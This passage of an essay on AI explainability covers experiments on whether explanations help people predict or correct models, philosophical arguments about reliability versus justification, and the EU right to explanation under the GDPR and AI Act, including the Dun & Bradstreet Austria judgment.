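Such experiments are expensive, so some researchers use language models as simulators in place of people. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour this way. The original explanations didn't help any of the five simulators predict what the models would do. After training, the explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. Mayne and colleagues (2026) had found that explanations of decisions about structured data did help, and the difference in tasks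 may account for the different results. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can make predictions without using the explanation, so their success is weak evidence that a person would understand it.

### What people can do after seeing an explanation

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. For ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were the same in every version.

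People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though doing so would have improved their own estimates. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected information overload, and the difference almost disappeared when they pointed out which apartments were unusual.

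More recent experiments also give mixed results. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people in four groups to estimate house prices. One group received no explanation, and the others received either a list of how important each input was, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave ranges instead of single values. Only the group that received ranges made significantly better estimates than the group that received no explanation.

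Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve people's understanding of the model. But participants could see the AI's estimate while they made their own, so the group with ranges may just have followed that estimate more closely. When the researchers hid the estimate and asked people to predict it, the groups did not differ significantly. The group with ranges also chose to let the AI decide more often, though not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

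Kruschel and colleagues tested understanding more directly in a preliminary study with 42 people. They trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data so that it would make noticeable mistakes. After studying plots of how each input affected the model's predictions, participants made their own, with an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 48 per cent of questions about the model's behaviour, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and 33 per cent of questions about where it went wrong, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

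These scores show that people understood something about the model, but not that the plots were the reason, because every participant saw the plots. People also know from experience that few others cycle in a strong wind, which may be why they could beat the model. Half the participants could ask a chatbot about the plots and the other half could read answers to common questions, but the two groups did equally well.

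Explanations in fluent prose may make mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o about strangers' incomes or whether students would pass a course. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

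The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of this increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. That finding is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy, but it would explain why relying more on a fairly accurate AI didn't help.

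A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people made a decision after seeing an AI's prediction and could revise their decision after seeing an explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81 to 62.04 per cent. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

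### When the two tests disagree

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that simulatability can be seen as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model does the predicting. If so, one test might seem enough, since an explanation that helps people predict a model presumably describes it correctly.

The toy network shows that an explanation can be clear and lead to correct predictions but still be false. Suppose the bank tells the second applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 0.45. She finds this clear and correctly predicts what would happen to her own application at incomes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. But the explanation is false, because with a district score of 0.25 she would have got the loan at her present income. A test that varies only her income can't reveal this, so the questions also have to vary inputs that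 the explanation doesn't mention.

An explanation can also be true but misunderstood. If the bank tells the applicant that her age has a SHAP value of 0, it describes the calculation correctly, but she may wrongly predict that applying at a later age would make no difference. Checking the value against the network would not reveal the misunderstanding, because the value is right. The bank would have to ask applicants what they concluded from it.

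The experiments with people leave a similar gap, because Marusich and colleagues measured how explanations affected decisions, not whether the explanations faithfully described how GPT-4o reached its predictions. When people followed a wrong prediction, the explanation may not have given the model's real reason, or it may have given that reason and people did not recognise it as bad. A more faithful explanation could help in the first case. In the second, people would need help judging the reason, for instance by seeing how often the model is wrong about similar students.

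## Can proven reliability or a justification replace an explanation?

A doctor who can't judge a model's reasons may still know how often it is wrong. If it is wrong less often than she is, she arguably has good grounds for following it without an explanation. Doctors have long used drugs on this basis. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people also trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, not because they understand how it works.

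Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because their theory of breast cancer implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them, but more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

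### From reliability to trust

The case for relying on opaque models can be written as an argument:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. People can find out whether a process is reliable by testing it from the outside, without following its steps.
3. Such tests have shown that some opaque models are reliable for particular tasks.
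4. Therefore, people can be justified in believing what these models predict in these tasks, even if nobody can follow how they do it.

The first premise is a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapt it to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. Let S be a person, p a claim about a simulation's results, t a time and m a reliable simulation. Then:

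If S's belief in p at t results from m, S's belief in p at t is justified.

Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may have been luck.

On Goldman's theory, someone can be justified in a belief without having any idea whether their method is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for thinking that the method is reliable, because scientists put a lot of work into checking their methods. Those reasons rest on further methods, which also have to be reliable, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends. But a hospital has the same problem when it trusts a thermometer, so the objection isn't specific to AI.

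Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence. The first combines verification, which checks that a program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models agree. For instance, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one predicted that it would affect a somewhat larger share of the population. The third is the past successes and failures of similar techniques, and the fourth is expert judgment, which they consider weak by itself.

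Reliability is harder to establish for a trained network. Nobody wrote down the rule it is supposed to implement, so verification can only confirm that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Several networks trained on the same records may agree only because they all learned the same fault in those records. Evidence of reliability must therefore come mostly from validation.

### What tests can miss

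Good evidence for a medical model would start with tests on patients whose records were not used in training, preferably from several hospitals with different populations. A trial would then compare patients whose doctors use the model with patients who receive standard care, and measure their health rather than the model's score. The hospital would also have to keep checking the model, because patients and treatments change.

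A well-known case shows why tests on past records are not enough. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed models that predict which patients with pneumonia will die. The most accurate was a neural network. But models trained on the records predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in a sense, because hospitals typically sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk.

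Suppose a hospital uses such a network to decide whom to send home. The policy could be deadly even if the network did very well on past records, because sending a patient with asthma home takes away the treatment that made the prediction true.

A defender of reliability can reply that the hospital tested the network for one task and used it for another. The network predicts who will die *given the usual care*, and doctors could use it to find patients who need more than that. Regulators should therefore approve models for specific uses, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. This seems right, but it makes the third premise harder to establish, because the hospital has to know which differences between the test and the real use matter, and a network may have learned other patterns like the asthma one that no doctor would think of.

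Rare cases are also difficult because a test may include too few of them. If a test on n patients finds no errors of some kind, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A trial with 3,000 patients and no fatal mistakes therefore can't rule out one fatal mistake per 1,000 patients. If only 60 of the patients have asthma, the trial can't rule out a fatal mistake rate of 5 per cent among them.

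Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, later argued that rare but very serious errors can undermine the claim that a model is reliable. Durán has defended computational reliabilism against this objection by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors. Any such defence has to consider how serious a model's errors are as well as how often they occur, since a model can be right 99.9 per cent of the time whether its mistakes are trivial or fatal.

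A reliable prediction doesn't settle what anyone should do with it. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues distinguish epistemic justification, which concerns whether a belief is well founded, from moral justification. A bank may be right that an applicant has a 73 per cent chance of defaulting. But accuracy tests can't establish whether the bank is morally or legally entitled to refuse her on that basis when her home address contributed to the estimate.

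### Asking for the goal itself

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) disputes that there is an important "black box problem." She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little help in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. She adds that people tend to want interpretability as a means to some other end, which they can often achieve more directly.

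For example, a regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination can compare refusals and defaults across groups without inspecting the model's weights. The pneumonia problem could also be fixed directly, by adding each patient's treatment to the records so that a model could learn that asthma is dangerous for patients who don't receive intensive care.

The argument works best when somebody can name the goal and measure whether the model achieves it. The hospital could add treatments to its records only after someone had noticed the problem with asthma, which is easier to notice when people can read the model's rules. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks interpretability may be irrelevant when errors do little harm or when only predictive performance matters, but that in many cases people can't reliably solve their problem without understanding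 how the model made its prediction.

### A good reason instead of the real one

Babic and colleagues defend the view that people affected by a decision don't need to know how a model reached it, as long as someone can show them that it was right. They draw on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine a man who donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have had a test at his doctor's without putting anyone at risk.

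They think methods like SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. They argue that a patient low in the queue for a kidney instead needs a normative reason, one that justifies the decision. The hospital could cite how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would probably add. It could also show that race and religion played no part. They think people can trust a model without understanding it if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

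Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal in an American court, where the appeal judge reviews the reasons the trial judge gave without asking what actually motivated the decision. They also imagine a transparent algorithm for the kidney queue that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding is not sufficient for trust, because understanding this algorithm would make people trust it less.

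Both examples can also be used to argue that explanations matter. If the trial judge had taken a bribe, his real reason would matter a great deal, as Babic and colleagues accept. People could object to the rule about sports cars only because the algorithm was transparent enough for them to find it. The hospital might have justified most places in the queue by need and expected benefit while the rule stayed hidden.

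### Can justifications do everything transparency was for?

On a bolder version of the view, a justifiable decision serves fairness, contestation and planning at least as well as a transparent algorithm. For example, the bank could add a second program that writes the best case it can for each of the network's recommendations, without describing how the network arrived at them. Bank staff would then read the case and decide whether it convinces them.

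On this view, fairness depends on consistent standards, which nobody can identify by inspecting a network's weights. A network may use home address, for example, because it tracks real differences in people's ability to repay. Auditors should therefore compare the reasons the bank gives across many cases, as they would with human loan officers, whose minds they can't read either.

In the toy network, for example, someone of the second applicant's age needs an income of 0.45 to get a loan in that applicant's district, but only about 0.19 in a district with a score of 0.25. A letter saying "your income is below 0.45" sounds reasonable by itself. An auditor could discover the double threshold by comparing the letter with the bank's decisions in other districts, but she would have to look at approvals as well as refusals, and banks don't usually have to justify approvals.

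The argument about contestation is that a decision is right or wrong because of the relevant facts and standards, not because of how a network reached it. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that a US health system used to allocate extra care, and found that it used expected medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. At the same level of expected spending, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Knowing how the algorithm calculated expected spending would not have shown whether spending was the right standard. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, also argue that people need to know the rationale for a decision to contest it, but they ask for this in addition to transparency about the system.

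The argument about planning is that a bank's network may respond to something an applicant can't change, such as age. A standard the bank can defend in public, such as a steady income, gives the applicant something to aim for.

These claims all depend on staff actually deciding by the reasons they state. If staff approve whatever the network recommends, an applicant can meet the stated standard and still be refused again, with a new justification. Defenders of the view expect staff to catch the network's mistakes, because a justification for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a bad inference. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they will, since fluent explanations seem to have led people to follow a language model even when it was wrong.

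Babic and colleagues don't want machines to write the justifications. They doubt that facts in a data set can determine which moral principle should take priority, and they point out that a whole population can be wrong, as many people were about slavery. Because writing justifications by hand takes time, they suggest that for many decisions people could apply for one, much as they would lodge an appeal.

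### A right to plan and to object

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people must be able to do when an institution has power over them. In 2009, Washington, D.C. began evaluating teachers with IMPACT, a complex proprietary model, and school officials used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh compares them to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of.

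She calls the missing ability informed self-advocacy. It includes having one's interests taken into account when others make the rules, planning one's behaviour around those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. For an interest to ground a right, it has to be weighty, widespread and under threat. The right must protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and it must come at a tolerable cost. She argues that a right to explanation meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. (This is a moral argument, and what European law actually grants is a separate matter.)

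Such a right would entitle people to know how the rules behind decisions caused the outcome and what reasons justify them. Vredenburgh also proposes that experts explain for free how a system affects the population as a whole.

Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace explanations with reliability. Even if the evaluation model were right about 95 per cent of teachers, the rest would have no way to show that it was wrong about them. Like the defenders of justifiability, she asks for normative reasons, but she also asks for causes, because an applicant can't plan around a standard that doesn't affect the outcome.

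A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a related idea, recourse, as instructions for the easiest way to get a decision reversed. These can involve correcting the record or dealing with a real shortcoming. An applicant whose income a clerk mistyped needs to know how to correct the record, and she may waste years if she is told only how to deal with a shortcoming.

This requires rules that somebody can state, though the bank does not have to explain every weight. But a large network may not follow any rule simple enough to put in a letter.

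### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should use models that are interpretable to begin with, such as short lists of rules, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would amount to the same model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it may not know which. Babic and colleagues compare such an explanation to a straight line, which can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

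Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. *How transparency changed over time* gives the example of the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, in which a simple algorithm predicted credit risk as well as a more complicated one. If this holds for the bank's own data, its large network is no more accurate than a simple model and much harder to understand.

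It will not hold everywhere. Babic and colleagues also favour interpretable models for critical decisions, but they point out that good ones are hard to find for text, images and genetic data. In the pneumonia case, Caruana and colleagues preferred more transparent models over the more accurate neural network because they could adjust the weight these gave to asthma. This protected patients with asthma, but a less accurate model will misjudge some other patients without anyone knowing which ones.

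A doctor can also read a model correctly and still misunderstand the disease. For example, a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk might wrongly conclude that asthma protects people. Someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma has to interpret the result.

### Doctors who question the model

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency is valuable for doctors as well as patients. If a doctor can see why a model recommends something, she can ask how those reasons bear on her own judgment and decide whether to change her mind. Lim and colleagues think this can improve her practice and so benefit her patients.

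Suppose a model gets about 95 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a doctor gets about 90 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14 per cent of cases, and the model will be right in about two thirds of those. A doctor who knows only the two accuracy figures should therefore always follow the model, which would make her right 95 per cent of the time. If the model's reasons allowed her to tell when it was wrong in a disagreement, she could be right in up to 99.5 per cent of cases.

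No real doctor would reach that limit, and the experiments described earlier found that explanations often fail to make people more accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* nevertheless argues that even approximate explanations can improve the accuracy of doctors working with AI and help them justify their decisions. Both could be true, since a heatmap that helps a radiologist may do nothing for someone guessing a stranger's income. A hospital should therefore test whether its doctors do better with the explanations than without them, which would provide the kind of evidence that defenders of reliability ask for.

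### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Critics of explainability often suspect a double standard. Doctors weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and general appearance in ways they can't fully explain, and two equally qualified doctors may reach different conclusions. When people give reasons, they may be inventing them afterwards. If we accept this from doctors, the critics say, we shouldn't reject a more accurate model for being opaque. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this a consistency argument, which holds that models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

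One answer is that people can be questioned and held responsible. A patient can ask her doctor whether he considered her asthma, and a hospital can discipline a doctor who keeps giving bad answers. A doctor with a strange prejudice also harms only his own patients, whereas a widely used model repeats its mistakes wherever it is deployed.

On the other hand, a model's reliability is easier to measure than a doctor's. A hospital can run a model on 10,000 old cases overnight, which would be impractical with a doctor. This is a fair reason to trust a tested model over an untested doctor, but only for uses that the old cases cover.

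Whether there is a double standard also depends on what people are asking for. We expect judges to give reasons but not to describe their neurons, so requiring a bank to give a complete account of a network's weights would hold the machine to a higher standard. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations of AI that are understandable but incomplete, which is much closer to what we expect from people. Vredenburgh avoids a double standard in another way, because the right she defends applies to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. If human officials can't explain their decisions either, she would raise the standard for them rather than lower it for machines.

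The comparison with medicines has another weakness. Doctors who prescribed aspirin had no version of it whose workings they understood, but a bank may well be able to choose a readable model that is just as accurate as an opaque one. Accepting aspirin doesn't commit anyone to accepting opacity that brings no benefit.

### The patient with asthma and the refused applicant

The pneumonia patient's doctor and the refused applicant would get different things from each proposal.

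| What they receive | Doctor deciding whether to send the patient home | Applicant with an estimated risk of 73 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of reliability | Good grounds for relying on the prediction if the patient gets the usual care, but not for sending her home | Reassures the bank about its losses, but doesn't reveal a typing error |
| A direct test of the goal | Shows whether patients do better when doctors use the model, if the trial includes enough people with asthma | Shows a regulator whether the bank treats groups differently, but not what she should do |
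| A justification | Reasons for or against intensive care that the doctor can check | Lets her dispute the bank's standard, and plan if staff really apply it |
| An explanation of the rules | Lets the patient or her family object if the hospital has misapplied them | Lets her plan, and correct a false entry |
| A readable model | Reveals the odd role of asthma, perhaps at some cost in accuracy | Gives her adviser the exact rule, perhaps at no cost in accuracy |
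| Reasons the professional can question | Lets the doctor add what she knows about intensive care | Helps her only if a loan officer uses them to question the estimate |

The patient mainly wants to survive. If a good trial showed that patients like her do better when doctors follow the model, she could reasonably prefer it to a less accurate one that her doctor understands. But if a clerk had mistyped the applicant's income, a more accurate model would not help her, because it would use the same wrong figure. She needs to see the income the bank recorded and the standard it applied.

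## What does European law require, from whom and toward whom?

When a program refuses a loan application in the European Union, the applicant can demand to see the income the bank recorded for her and to learn how the program used it. Both rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that build or use AI systems, each owed to a particular audience. None of the provisions discussed here requires anyone to understand a neural network as a whole.

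### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main judgment on the right to an explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerns CK, a woman in Austria. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The judgment describes how she tried to find out the reason.

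CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this information did not enable her to understand how the score was produced.

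That decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, thought the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which had to work out exactly what the company owed her and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that the company had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
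- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also said that Dun & Bradstreet should give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

CK had good reason to check the information she had received, because it said her credit standing was very good, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people must be able to verify what a company tells them. It feared that companies could otherwise give false information, which would make the right useless.

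### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a contract or the person's consent allows a company to make such a decision, she can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, in the preamble, does, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and are not binding by themselves.

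In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people no right to have individual decisions explained. Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require this information in notices that companies give when they obtain someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets people request information later, but if the phrase means the same there, a general description of the system would be enough.

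Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to exercise her rights under the GDPR. They read Articles 13 to 15 as providing a right to explanation, whether or not the text uses that word.

The CJEU sided with the defenders of the right, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Its main argument was that the right is meant to let people contest a decision and give their view of it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

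The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words mean "significant". The English and German words can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. Their reading is close to the definition of transparency by Hayes and colleagues. Here the audience is the affected person, and the purpose is to let that person contest the decision.

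The judgment only partly answers the sceptics' point about timing. The judges treated the notices and the right of access as parts of a whole, but did not say how much a company must explain before it makes a decision.

They also dealt only with decisions under Article 22, so a bank might try to avoid the duty by having an employee sign each refusal. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), makes this harder. In that case, a credit agency calculated a probability and a bank made the lending decision. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that the judges held the calculation itself to be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. But if loan officers really weigh the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

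### Why a formula is not enough

The bank's toy network from the earlier sections fits into one formula:

total = −max(0, 1.5 × income − 2 × age + 0.75 × address) + 2 × max(0, −2 × income − age + 3.5 × address)

Anyone who can work with this formula can calculate the result for any applicant, but most applicants can't.

The CJEU ruled that neither describing every step of the process in detail nor merely handing over a complex formula satisfies Article 15 of the GDPR. The judges thought neither would be concise and intelligible, as the GDPR requires. But a company can't use complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation.

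The company must instead explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. She has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which is an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the second applicant which of her data it used and what income would have got her the loan.

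The words "actually applied" rule out some of the alternatives to explanation. A bank could not meet this duty by having a second program write the most convincing case for each refusal if that case did not describe how the network had treated the applicant's data. Proving that the network is usually right would not meet it either.

Under the judgment, a bank could still attach a formula to a plain explanation, and an applicant's adviser might find the formula very useful. But the judges did not endorse the expert's list, and they left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

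A different part of Article 15 covers the mistyped income. It gives people a right of access to their data, partly so that they can check whether the data are correct, and Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. The applicant can therefore find the clerk's mistake without any explanation of the network.

Both rights apply to CK's conflicting scores. If Dun & Bradstreet never showed her the credit profile it prepared for the phone operator, she can demand it as her own personal data. The company must also explain how it reached the result in that profile and why that result differed from the one it gave her.

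A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. "We gave your data equal weighting" is easy to follow, but it did not explain why CK was refused. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped her test whether the company applied its rule consistently. The judges required the explanation to be true, but they did not give her a general right to everything she would need to verify it herself.

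### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Its decision should not leave the person with no information.

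This procedure also offers a way to check the explanation. For example, a court could use other customers' scores to check whether the company had described its rule correctly, and CK would not see those customers' data.

It works only if the authority or court has the expertise to examine the material, and it can be too slow for most people to pursue over a small contract. In CK's case, which concerned a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the federal court's decision that CK should have received an explanation and the CJEU's ruling on what the explanation must contain.

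### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. If the bank bought its network from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed many of the Act's dates shortly before most of its remaining rules were due to apply. The table includes the GDPR for comparison.

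| Provision | Who must act | Toward whom | What for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever controls the data | The person the decision concerns | To contest the decision or comment on it | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | To interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
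| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Affected person | To understand the decision and assert her rights | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | People who deal with AI or see what it generates | To know that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Authorities and companies that build on the model | To supervise it, or to use it lawfully | 2 August 2025 |

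**Article 13** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers are able "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. For the bank, these might include a warning that the network is less accurate for applicants under 25. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output "where applicable", which leaves some doubt about whether a provider must build such means or only describe any that exist.

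**Article 86** gives the refused applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk). The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A manual for businesses from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

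Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a program, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that a program makes alone. Article 86 could therefore help a job candidate whom a recruiter rejected after considering both a program's ranking and her references. It does not apply where EU law already gives people the same right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

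The deployer can explain only what it knows. The municipality in the recruitment case, for example, could not have told a candidate whether a person or the software had scored her answers. Article 13 should help, since a score is hard to interpret if the deployer doesn't know what produced it. But its stated purpose is to help deployers use the system, not to help them answer the people affected.

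**Article 50** requires only notice. Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. This applies whatever the system's level of risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The amendment gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the markings if their generators were already on the market in August. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and its AI Office has produced a voluntary code on marking.

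Article 50 does little for a loan applicant. If she asks the bank's chatbot about interest rates, the article requires that she know she is talking to a machine. But it does not require anyone to tell her that an AI system is scoring her application, because she is not interacting with that system.

**Article 53** covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build into their products. Providers of these models must document how they trained and tested them, and give the documents to authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model needs this information to write truthful instructions for a municipality that uses the tool. The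 public gets only a summary of the training content.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these duties began applying to newly released models in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists 2 August 2027 as the deadline for providers of older models to comply.

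Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the systems comply. Under the amendment, an equality body that suspects that the bank's network discriminates can ask the authority that supervises AI products for such documents. That authority must obtain them from the provider or the bank if necessary. But Article 11, like Article 13, does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

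### Does Article 86 apply yet?

The amended list of dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the general date of 2 August 2026. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave the same date before the amendment. The legislators rewrote dozens of provisions but left Article 86 unchanged, which suggests that people have had the right it grants since August.

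This conclusion has two problems. First, Article 86 applies to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the rules that make the listed systems high-risk are in Article 6, which is deferred. Second, although the list itself is not deferred and clearly includes credit scoring, Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and without it nobody can say for certain which systems are exempt.

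The other problem seems more serious. The high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to "operators", including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before then only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, Article 111 therefore keeps Article 86 from applying to any credit-scoring system that banks use today unless its design changes in this way.

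It would also have lasting effects, because the exemption covers new copies of an old system as long as the design stays the same. If a software firm sold the bank a scoring system in November 2027 and nobody changed its design significantly, the bank might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

A court could still interpret Article 111 more narrowly. The European Parliament and Council's reasons for the exemption mention continued sales and additional certification, which matter to the companies that make systems. Article 86 is about how a deployer treats a person, and a bank does not have to redesign a network to explain a decision. But Article 111 is worded broadly, so for now it would be risky for an applicant to rely on Article 86 alone.

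She can still use the GDPR if the decision was fully automated or the bank drew strongly on the score. The delay mainly affects people like the job candidate whose recruiter really weighed other evidence. That candidate may not know that a program ranked her, because Article 26, which includes the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide about them, is also deferred.

A court in Sofia has already asked the CJEU about Article 86 in two requests. One comes from a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer who did not pay his bills. He argued that Article 86 covers the automatic calculation of his fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025). The questions, set out in the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), include whether a judge may demand the source code, the algorithm and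 the "black box data". It is doubtful that Article 86 covers the case, since calculating phone bills does not obviously fit anything in Annex III.

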